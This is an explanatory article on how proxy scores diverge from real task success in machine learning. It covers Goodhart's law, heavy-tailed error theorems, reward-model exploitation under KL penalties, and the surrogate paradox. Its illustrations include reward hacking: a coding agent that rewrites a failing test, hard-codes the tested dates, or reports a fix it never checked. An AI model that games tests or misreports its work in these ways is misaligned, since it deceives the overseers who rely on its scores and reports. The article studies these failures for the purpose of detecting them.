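# How proxy signals diverge from real task success in machine learning evaluation, and how to detect it early

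## Proxy signals, target outcomes and the gap between them

Machine learning systems learn from scores, and people use scores to compare and choose them. What people want from a system is usually slow or difficult to observe, so they score something easier to measure. For example, a programmer who wants a fault in a program fixed can have a computer check in a few seconds whether the program passes its tests. The *target outcome* is what the people running a system want from it, here that the fault is actually fixed. A *proxy signal*, or proxy, is an easier measurement that they use in its place, here the test result.

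Proxies are rarely avoidable. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), a survey of proxy failure from economics to ecology, gives three reasons: many goals cannot be observed directly, nobody can foresee every consequence of an action, and choosing consistently among options requires a ranking, which in practice means a single number.

### Where scores come from and what they decide

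Most language models are first trained to reduce a number called the *loss*. The model predicts the next item in a text, usually a word or part of a word, and the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the item that actually came next. A procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss over an enormous quantity of text. The loss doesn't measure whether a program works or an answer is true.

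*Reinforcement learning* usually comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, a *grader* gives the attempt a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a set of tests or a *reward model*, which is a second model trained on human judgements to predict which answers people would prefer. A reward model is therefore a proxy for a person's verdict, which is already a proxy for how good the answer is.

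A *patch* is a proposed change to a program's code, and reviewers read it as a *diff*, a list of the lines removed and added. A *unit test* is a short piece of code that runs one part of the program on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. A *coding agent* is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands, so it can work through a task of many steps by itself. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

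Proxies guide decisions at every stage. In training, the loss or reward determines every adjustment to the model. Developers save copies of the model during training, called *checkpoints*, and keep the one that scores best on some benchmark. Researchers and buyers also use benchmarks to compare finished models, and a company looks at a collection of such scores before releasing a model, perhaps along with a small trial. These uses vary widely in *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard training, search or selection pushes towards a high proxy score. Picking one of twenty checkpoints applies much less pressure than a training run with many thousands of adjustments.

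### One bug fix, measured six ways

Suppose a calendar program moves some appointments by an hour when the clocks change. A user reports the bug, a coding agent writes a patch, and we want to know whether the patch is any good.

The fastest check takes milliseconds and measures how much of the agent's patch matches the text of a fix that a human programmer wrote for the same fault. But a patch that copies the human fix with one plus sign changed to a minus matches almost perfectly and leaves the calendar broken, while a correct patch in a different file hardly matches at all. A language model can grade the diff on more than its wording, but if it doesn't run the program, it is still grading how the code reads without testing whether it works. Another signal is the agent's *work report*, its own account of what it did and achieved. The agent may report that the calendar now works after trying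 only one date, or none.

Running the tests is the first direct check of what the program does, but tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. If the only relevant test uses 29 March, a patch that adds an hour on 29 March and does nothing else will pass. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the program, would probably spot that within a minute of looking, but may not look for two weeks. Maintainers also reject working fixes because the code is untidy or because somebody else submitted a fix first. The last kind of evidence comes from use, when the patch is released and nobody complains for half a year. Of the six kinds of evidence, this is the hardest to get and the closest to what the user wanted. But a lack of complaints may only mean that few people schedule anything at that hour.

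So none of the six is the target outcome. People can check a proxy against a *reference measure*, a more trusted measurement that takes more resources to obtain and is still imperfect. The same measurement can serve in either role. For example, tests are a reasonable reference for checking a model's opinion of the diff, and they are also a proxy for the maintainer's decision.

Take an invented batch of 100 patches, with the tests as proxy and the maintainer as reference:

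| | Maintainer accepts | Maintainer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Tests fail | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The 25 patches that pass the tests but that the maintainer rejects are *false passes*. The 5 that fail the tests but that the maintainer accepts are *false fails*. The *gap* is the difference between the two scores on a common scale, here 70 minus 50, or 20 points. It also equals false passes minus false fails, so a small gap means the tests are roughly right on average but doesn't guarantee that they are right about any particular patch. With 20 of each, the gap would be zero, but the tests would still give the wrong result for 40 of the 100 patches.

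Calculating a gap also requires both measurements to be on the same scale. A success rate of 50 per cent can't be subtracted from a loss of 1.3, so an evaluator has to convert the loss into a predicted success rate first, or only check whether models with lower loss also succeed more often. The gap depends on both measurements, so the same tests may well show a different gap if success is judged by six months of use instead of by the maintainer.

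### Steady error, lost connection, reversal

A 20-point gap today is little help in predicting what happens if developers now train the agent to pass more tests. The three possible outcomes below, again with invented numbers, show the percentage of patches that pass after successive rounds of training.

The tests may simply be too lenient, by the same amount throughout:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
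|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Maintainers | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Gap | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Developers can subtract this error if they know its size. Even if they don't, they will still pick the right checkpoint, because the two scores rise together.

Or the tests may lose their connection with the maintainers' verdict once training leans on them:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
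|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Maintainers | 30 | 40 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Gap | 20 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 45 |

At first the agent passes more tests mostly by fixing more faults, but later it passes them in other ways. Subtracting the earlier 20-point gap from the test pass rate at round 4 would give an estimated acceptance rate of 70 per cent, but the maintainers accept 45 per cent of the patches. The extra training wasted money but did not make the patches worse.

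In the worst case they are worse:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Maintainers | 30 | 40 | 45 | 38 | 25 |
| Gap | 20 | 20 | 25 | 42 | 65 |

The agent may have learned to write special cases for the tested dates that break its code for nearby dates. A developer who selects the checkpoint with the best test score now gets the worst of the five checkpoints.

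*Divergence* means that the gap grows as optimisation of the proxy continues, up to the point where the target outcome stops improving or declines. A steady error isn't divergence, however large it is. Test scores are the same in all three cases, and so are the maintainers' verdicts in rounds 0 and 1. Neither watching the proxy alone nor making one early check against the reference would therefore distinguish the three cases.

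### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered divergence well before machine learning researchers did. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the growth of some measure of the money supply. Each country tended to pick the measure that had until then had the most stable relationship with national income. Britain had also adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) described the experience of operating it as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Charles Goodhart, later Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, first presented the paper at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank lists it as the first reference to Goodhart's law.

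By 1975 many of the old relationships had broken down. In a later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the jump in inflation would have disturbed them anyway, but he noticed that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that countries had chosen as targets. The comparison with the other measures matters because the turbulence of 1973 and 1974 could explain much of the breakdown by itself. Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a throwaway line and based it on limited evidence.

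The American social scientist Donald Campbell had a similar idea at about the same time. His paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) built on a talk from May 1974, so he has some claim to priority. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. The last part goes further than Goodhart's law. In education, for example, it implies that relying on test scores for decisions may harm the schooling as well as make the scores less reliable.

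The usual wording of Goodhart's law came later, in Strathern's (1997) *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's comment on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." As McIntyre (2000) points out, she was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her sentence drops an important qualifier, Goodhart's "tend to". John and colleagues argue for the weaker claim that rewarding or selecting by an imperfect proxy creates pressure towards divergence, which other forces may hold in check. Sometimes nothing holds it in check, as in Hanoi in 1902, when French officials paid a bounty for every rat's tail. Rats without tails began to appear around the city, and some residents bred rats. When the scheme ended, they released the now worthless animals and the rat population surged.

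### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for lucky errors. A developer who tries fifty checkpoints on a short benchmark and keeps the top scorer has probably kept one that is both good and lucky, and its score will drop on fresh questions. If skill and luck vary equally and both follow a bell curve, about half of the winner's lead over the average is luck. This affects every inexact measure, but the effect is mild, since the winner still beats a random pick on average. It may even have played some part in Goodhart's own case, because a central bank that picks the measure with the steadiest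 record is partly selecting for luck.

In the *extremal* variant, optimisation moves the system into a range where the earlier relationship between proxy and target doesn't hold. Manheim and Garrabrant's machine learning example is a model that fits too simple a curve because the more complicated terms hardly matter in the available data. Selecting for high values on that curve leads to regions where those terms matter a great deal. Similarly, a reward model that has learned from one-page answers that more detail is better may give its highest scores to forty-page answers.

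*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the people in charge intervene in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal. For example, careful programmers write both good patches and helpful comments, so comments predict patch quality. If a developer rewards a model for writing comments, the model learns to write more of them without necessarily writing better patches.

The *adversarial* kind involves somebody else with different goals. A company that wants first place on a public leaderboard can train its model on the benchmark's questions. A buyer then can't learn much from the score about how well the model answers other questions.

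The four often occur together and are not always easy to tell apart. A coding agent that rewrites a failing test so that it passes has tampered with the measure, so the failure looks causal. Whether it is also adversarial depends on whether one thinks the agent has a goal of its own. John and colleagues would say that this question doesn't need to be settled first, because trial and selection will find such shortcuts without anyone intending them.

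The rewritten test is also an example of *reward hacking*, gaining a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grader without doing the intended task. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses the term more loosely, for any case in which maximising a simplified reward leads to unexpected and often undesirable behaviour. The narrower sense is worth keeping because many false passes involve no exploit. For example, an agent may misread the user's complaint and write a patch whose faults the tests happen to miss.

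*Overfitting* is narrower in a different way. An overfitted model does better on its training examples than on new examples of the same kind under the same scoring rule. Developers can detect this easily by testing the model on examples held back from training. But held-back examples don't help when the scoring rule is wrong everywhere. If the people who wrote the calendar tests never thought about meetings across two time zones, the tests they held back will omit them too.

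### What exactly goes wrong?

Philosophers disagree about why pursuing a proxy is harmful. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple on a long European holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners because they had not reached the daily step count on their fitness trackers. Value capture happens when an external, usually simplified version of a value comes to dominate someone's reasoning without being adapted to them. Nguyen argues that people do better when they adjust their values in light of experience, and that a ready-made metric replaces that adjustment. Consenting to the metric doesn't solve this problem, and a better metric probably won't either, because large institutions need measures that stay rigid across many settings. But someone who counts steps for a few months, asks whether she feels healthier, and gives up the tracker if she doesn't is not value-captured.

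Neth agrees that something goes wrong but doubts that distortion alone explains it. Every proxy distorts by definition, yet a proxy can still be worth using when the full value is too complicated to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes. In outline, Neth's answer is that this happens when the things the proxy leaves out matter so much that no gain in the proxy can compensate for driving them to their minimum.

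Developers can measure the loss against the best attainable result or against the starting point. Suppose the best attainable result for the calendar agent was its peak, when maintainers accepted 45 per cent of its patches. If training stops after the rate has fallen to 38 per cent, the agent is 7 points below its best but still 8 points above the original 30 per cent. One more round of training lowers the rate to 25 per cent, which is worse than not training at all.

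Nguyen's account is closer to Neth's than it looks, because Nguyen also defends self-made values mainly by their results, in that they fit a person's life better. The accounts differ on a team that reviews its test score every month and is ready to drop it. Nguyen would count that team as uncaptured, but on Neth's account it can still do a lot of damage if what the score omits is hard to see. Neth also defends people who replace a benchmark for intelligence when an AI system beats it, because doing so is often sensible if the benchmark was only ever a proxy. The most modest remedy Neth considers is to stop optimising once the true value starts to fall and then look for a better proxy, which assumes that somebody can tell when the true value is falling.

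## What mathematical theory shows about optimising an imperfect measure

Whether optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true value depends largely on the proxy's errors, especially how often very large errors occur. In the simplest model, the true value never falls. Each candidate, such as a patch, an answer or a checkpoint, has a true value G and a proxy score M = G + error. G and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

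### Picking the best of a hundred

If a candidate scores m, how much of that is true value? G and the error have the same distribution and contribute to the sum in the same way, so there is no reason to expect one to be larger than the other. They add up to m, so each is m/2 on average. Writing E[G | M = m] for the average of G among candidates that score exactly m:

E[G | M = m] = m/2

If the two variances differ, the fraction is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)) instead of one half, so less of the score reflects G when the proxy is noisier.

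Now suppose a developer scores 100 candidates and keeps the best. M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore about 3.55 and its expected true value about 1.77. The same calculation works for other numbers of candidates:

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value |
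|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The true value G improves by half as much as the score M. The gap between them keeps growing, but the true value also keeps rising, and a developer who knows the two variances can correct for the gap exactly. However, the score becomes worse at telling candidates apart near the top. The correlation between M and G is 0.71 among all candidates, about 0.30 among the top 1 per cent by score, and about 0.22 among the top 0.01 per cent.

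### When errors have heavy tails

The halving rule works because a normal distribution makes large errors extremely rare. Many real quantities have *heavy tails*, meaning that the chance of exceeding a level x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. An example is an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x above 1, while G remains normal.

Suppose the developer keeps only candidates that score above 10. An average candidate, with G = 0, needs an error above 10 to pass, and an excellent one, with G = 2, needs an error above 8. With the heavy-tailed error, their chances are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 512, so the excellent candidate is less than twice as likely to pass. If errors were normal, it would be about 80 million times as likely. Because only about 1 candidate in 44 has a G of 2 or more, most of those that pass under the heavy-tailed error are ordinary candidates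 with a very large error. If the developer raises the threshold to 100, the excellent candidate is only about 6 per cent more likely to pass than the average one, so selection hardly depends on G.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result about selecting candidates whose measured score exceeds a threshold. If the measurement error is independent of the true value G and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected candidates approaches the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and G has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates instead grows without limit.

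El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between the measure M and the goal G among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law *weak* if this correlation goes to zero as selection gets stricter, which makes further selection useless, and *strong* if it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful.

Two of their cases have a goal, G, spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the first, the error follows an exponential distribution, so its chance of exceeding a level falls by the same factor for each unit the level rises. Once the selection threshold is above 1, the amount by which a selected candidate exceeds it does not depend on G, so the correlation between the measure and G among selected candidates is exactly zero. With an average error of 0.1, the average true value of the selected candidates is 0.90 at every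 threshold above 1.

In the second, the error follows a power law, like the 1/x³ error above. When such an error exceeds x, it averages 1.5x, so the more error a candidate needs to clear the bar, the further it overshoots on average. With a bar of 10, candidates with G = 0 that clear it score 15 on average, while those with G = 1 score 14.5. As the bar rises, the average true value of the candidates that clear it first goes up, then drops sharply and ends at 0.5, the same as with no selection.

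Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, argued that correlation is only a first check and that what matters is the average of G itself. They defined the cases again by what happens as the bar m rises:

| Case | Correlation of M and G when M > m | Average of G when M > m |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays above zero | Approaches G's maximum |
| Benign | Goes to zero | Approaches G's maximum |
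| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Any | Approaches G's minimum |

Normal errors are the *benign* case, since E[G | M > m] grows without limit even though the correlation disappears. The new definitions also reclassify some old examples. A uniformly distributed goal with a power-law error was strong under the 2024 definition, because the correlation becomes negative, but is only weak in the 2025 table, because the average of G tends to 0.5 rather than 0. The meaning of "strongly Goodharted" therefore depends on which definition a writer is using.

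### How much comfort is a high correlation?

When the gap between proxy and goal has a heavy tail, even mild selection on the proxy may backfire. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for how selective a developer can safely be. With an overall correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, the limit is the top 49 per cent. With 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent, and safely taking the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

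The reversal can also begin much later than this rule suggests. In one of their calculations, where the goal and the error both have power-law tails but the goal's is thinner, it appears only once selection is as strict as about 1 in 4 million. A developer who tested the proxy by picking the best of a thousand would see only improvement.

These results assume that the error is independent of G. Without that assumption, the outcome can be worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, yet selecting on M drives the average of G towards minus infinity because the error's tail is heaviest where G is lowest. For example, a reward model's errors might average zero for answers of every quality, but the model might occasionally give gibberish an extremely high score. An evaluator who checked the average and spread of its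 errors separately for good and bad answers would find nothing wrong.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when goal and error are normally distributed, optimisation can stay benign even if the two are correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error. But they also give a case in which large errors tend to go with small values of the goal, G, and there a lighter tail makes the average of G fall faster. Predicting the effect of optimisation therefore requires some knowledge of how the errors relate to the goal, as well as of tail thickness.

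User feedback could produce such a relationship. In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a recommendation system learns from users' stated preferences, which drift towards what they have already seen. The proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 possible settings of the system, the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the best proxy score achieves only 986 on the goal, when 56,539 was attainable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this toy model only as suggestive.

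### Keeping a trained model close to its starting point

Training changes a model's behaviour gradually rather than choosing from a fixed list. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Developers often discourage the policy from straying far from the original model by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The distance is usually measured by *KL divergence*, which is unrelated to the divergence between proxy and target. KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the original model. It is 0 for identical policies and about 3.6 for picking the best of 100 outputs.

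Kwa and colleagues proved that when the error has a heavy tail, keeping a policy close to the original doesn't limit how much it can exploit the reward model. In the earlier example, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the original 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise produces an output with an error above 10,000. Its average score rises by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. A policy that does this once in 100,000 times, with errors above a million, gets the same rise with a KL divergence of about 0.0003. Almost every output is unchanged, so the average true value is almost unchanged too. If scores were normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.02 could raise the average by at most 0.2 standard deviations.

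The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalty would more likely let both the reward and the KL divergence grow, so real improvement would still be possible. They also note that a bounded reward rules out this failure. A pass-or-fail test suite, for example, gives a bounded reward, though it can still pass bad patches.

### Almost every proxy is hackable

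When could optimising one reward make things worse by another? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under the first reward function, and J₂(π) the same under the second. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

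In other words, some change of policy is an improvement by one measure and a deterioration by the other. (They use "reward hacking" in a broad sense, much as Neth does.)

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Among the eight possible combinations of clean rooms, this proxy never ranks one above another that the owner values more.

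But if the robot can act at random, the proxy and the owner can rank two policies in opposite orders. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, scores 0.5 on both measures. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the owner's measure. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that, when policies may use any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is the same for every policy or the two rank all policies identically.

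Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. If those directions differ even slightly for the proxy and the true reward, moving in some other direction raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A policy can change its probabilities by tiny amounts, so some policy lies in that direction. Considering only policies that nearly maximise the proxy doesn't help, because small changes are still possible.

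When the list of policies is finite, there may be no switch between them that raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any true reward and any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, some useful proxy exists that isn't equivalent to the true reward and still can't be hacked. A developer choosing among twenty checkpoints is in this easier position, but the proxy they use may still be hackable.

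Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimised. The theorem supports the first claim but is not enough to establish the second. A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never move from one policy to the other. Some of these reversals are also harmless. A dishwashing reward is hackable because a policy could score terribly at dishwashing but have a wonderful effect on the world, such as solving climate change, though Skalse and colleagues say an agent is very unlikely to do this while learning to wash dishes. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability doesn't tell us whether the policy that training actually produces is beneficial or harmful.

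### Where the turning point comes from

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same geometry to explain why the true reward often rises before it falls. In an invented example, a coding agent gets one point for each fault it fixes and one for each comment it writes, but its developers care only about the faults. Fixing a fault takes two hours, and writing a comment takes one. The agent has twelve hours and can write at most eight comments.

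| Stage of training | Faults fixed | Comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All twelve hours in use | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| End | 2 | 8 | 10 |

At first the agent has time to spare, and the quickest way to gain points is to repair more faults and write more comments. Once all its time is in use, it can gain points only by doing less of one to do more of the other. Skipping one repair frees time for two comments, which earn more points, so the total keeps rising while the number of repairs falls.

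In general, the possible policies fill a region with flat walls. Inside the region, training moves straight in the proxy's direction, so the true reward must rise if the angle between the two rewards' directions is less than 90 degrees. When training reaches a wall, it has to move along the wall in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward. Each further wall changes the direction again and carries the same risk. The risk is smaller when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

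The geometry also suggests when to stop training. After each turn, the proxy rises more slowly per unit of distance travelled. If the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the rule is to stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's direction vector. In the example, the angle between "faults plus comments" and "faults only" is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, so the rule stops training at four faults, where the true reward peaks.

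But the rule is deliberately pessimistic. It stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle would fall. "Comments only" is also 45 degrees from the proxy, and if the developers had wanted that, stopping would have left them with four comments when eight were possible.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids of squares with a goal in one corner, with randomly generated pairs of rewards. The true reward dropped below its peak in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Early stopping prevented the drop every time, but it lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the kind of environment. The 19.3 per cent figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models. A more important limitation is that early stopping relies on θ, the developer's bound on the angle. If θ is too small, the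 result can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

The true value doesn't have to rise and then fall, either. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting more and more aggressively from a model's outputs must lower the true value. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the true value can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then improve.

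### How far a given amount of human judgement goes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an extreme case of optimising a proxy that is imperfect because people supplied limited information. They prove that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the proxy will do worse than an agent with no information, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. Even with little information, some proxy still brings a gain over the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. They call this Goldilocks' law.

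Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, put numbers on a more ordinary setting. Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons, in which a person says which of two answers is better. Let n be the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows. If true rewards follow a normal distribution, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

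√min(log n, K).

Two limits produce this formula. A policy that stays within K of the original can't gain more than √(2K) standard deviations, however good its information. The second limit comes from the data, since n comparisons involve at most 2n different answers. The comparisons provide no useful information about other answers, so the policy can't beat the best of those 2n, which lies at most about √(2 log 2n) standard deviations above average. The smaller limit applies, so Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow in line with log n.

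Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only raises log n from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data supports about twice the KL divergence and 1.4 times the gain. The theorem gives a ceiling on the gain. It doesn't prove that the true reward falls once K passes the recommended value, although experiments with imperfect reward models have found such falls.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller models on its comparisons. The formula explained between 94.7 and 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best achievable gain as n changed. Growth proportional to n or to √n fitted far worse. Plain log n fitted almost as well as the formula, and slightly better for the smallest model with noisy comparisons, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence that the gain grows slowly. They have not yet tested the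 formula with human judges, or with policies that are trained rather than only selected or reweighted.

### The surrogate paradox

In the cases so far, the proxy failed because someone selected or trained on it too hard. A single change can also raise the proxy and lower the target, even when a higher proxy causes the target to improve. Medical statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, because their term for a proxy for a patient's outcome is a *surrogate*.

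Suppose a subscription service tests a new design and measures daily use instead of cancellations, which take months to appear. Ninety per cent of its users are loyal and 10 per cent are at risk of leaving.

| | Share of users | Change in daily use | Retention before | Retention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 90% | +2 minutes | 98% | 98% |
| At risk | 10% | −5 minutes | 60% | 30% |
| All | 100% | +1.3 minutes | 94.2% | 91.2% |

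Average use rises by 1.3 minutes and retention falls by 3 points. More use may well make any given user more likely to stay, but the extra minutes went to people who were staying anyway. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern as an extreme case of a common problem on streaming services. People with more free time both watch more and cancel less, so the correlation between watching and staying overstates the effect of watching on staying.

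In *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) define the surrogate paradox as a case in which a treatment has a positive average effect on the surrogate, the surrogate has a positive average effect on the outcome, and yet the treatment has a negative average effect on the outcome. They illustrate it with hypothetical figures for a drug against irregular heartbeat. For 70 per cent of patients, the drug raises the chance of a regular heartbeat from 2 to 99 per cent, but these patients would almost certainly survive either way. For the other 30 per cent, a regular heartbeat raises the chance of survival from 0 to 98 per cent, but the drug lowers their chance of a regular heartbeat from 98 to 79 per cent. On average, the drug makes a regular heartbeat 62 points more likely and a regular heartbeat raises survival by 30 points, but the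 drug lowers survival by 5 points. They also cite a report of a real case, in which the heart drug Tambocor suppressed irregular heartbeats but led to more than 50,000 deaths.

They also found a condition that rules out the paradox. It applies when the treatment works only through the surrogate and researchers have measured both the surrogate and the outcome in an untreated group. The surrogate's average effect on the outcome must exceed a threshold calculated from the data, so a positive effect alone isn't enough. In the heart example, the threshold is about 37 points and the effect is 30, so the data can't rule out the paradox. If the condition fails, the paradox may still be absent, but no other analysis of the same data could establish that.

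*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them didn't consider it a prevalent concern that an effect might change sign between the short and the long run, and they thought the literature exaggerates this problem because reversals are interesting. In 95 per cent of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision whether to launch a change would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft reported that it couldn't find a single experiment in which a statistically significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction.

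They report that reversals are more common when a platform changes how it weighs content quality, when a game pushes players hard to spend money, and in some pricing experiments. YouTube, for example, lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. Facebook removed several quality terms from its ranking for some users, who were more active after a month and less active after two years.

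This is good evidence that the effect of a typical product change doesn't reverse sign, but weaker evidence about optimisation. Much of it compares early and late readings of the same quantity, which is an easier test than using minutes watched to predict cancellations. Few experiments run long enough to reveal a slow reversal. The workshop also left out the combined effect of many changes. Platforms of this size run at least 10,000 experiments a year and keep the changes that score well, and the theory predicts trouble from that repeated selection.

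### A proxy that provably works

Machine learning also has a proxy with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose the target is a spam filter's error rate, the share of messages it misclassifies. Training can't easily minimise this rate directly, because a tiny adjustment to the model usually changes no decisions and so doesn't show which direction reduces errors. Developers therefore minimise a smooth proxy, most often the logarithmic loss. If the model assigns a message probability q of being spam, its loss is −log q when the message is spam and −log(1 − q) when it isn't.

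If 70 per cent of messages of a certain kind are spam and a filter gives each a spam probability of q, its average loss on them is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.7. A filter that blocks everything above one half then blocks these messages, which is also the decision with the fewest errors. The same holds for any percentage, so a model that minimises the loss for every kind of message also minimises the error rate. Statisticians call a loss with this property *consistent*. If a model's average loss is within d of the lowest possible, its error rate is within √(2d) of the lowest possible. For example, a loss within 0.005 of its minimum puts the error rate within 10 percentage points of its minimum.

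Consistency is much stronger than correlation, because it means that optimising the proxy loss far enough must also bring the error rate close to its minimum. This holds because the loss and the error rate are computed from the same labels and examples. Minimising a consistent loss for predicting whether a patch passes its tests leads to the best possible predictor of passing tests, but doesn't guarantee that it predicts whether a maintainer would accept the patch.

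Even with the right labels, the guarantee applies only near the optimum. Further away, a model with a lower loss can make more errors. For example, a model that always gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 has an average loss of 0.67 and makes no errors. A model that gives the correct class 0.99 for nine messages in ten and 0.40 for the tenth has an average loss of only 0.10, but it gets 10 per cent of messages wrong.

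Real models never quite reach the optimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) divides the shortfall into three standard parts. The model may be unable to represent the best solution (approximation error), its training data are only a sample (estimation error), and training stops before finding the best model it could (optimisation error). More capacity, data and computing power can shrink all three errors, but they don't correct wrong labels.

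### The tail nobody has measured

Applying any of these results requires knowing something about the particular system. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues requires a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which a developer can estimate only with some access to the true reward. The results on selection depend on the shape of the error's tail, which is harder to determine.

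Maier and colleagues use this to argue for a limit on how far anyone optimises general-purpose AI systems. Their premises are that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance and that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation. The first premise is well supported. The second goes beyond the theorems, which show what follows from each kind of tail but not which kind real systems have.

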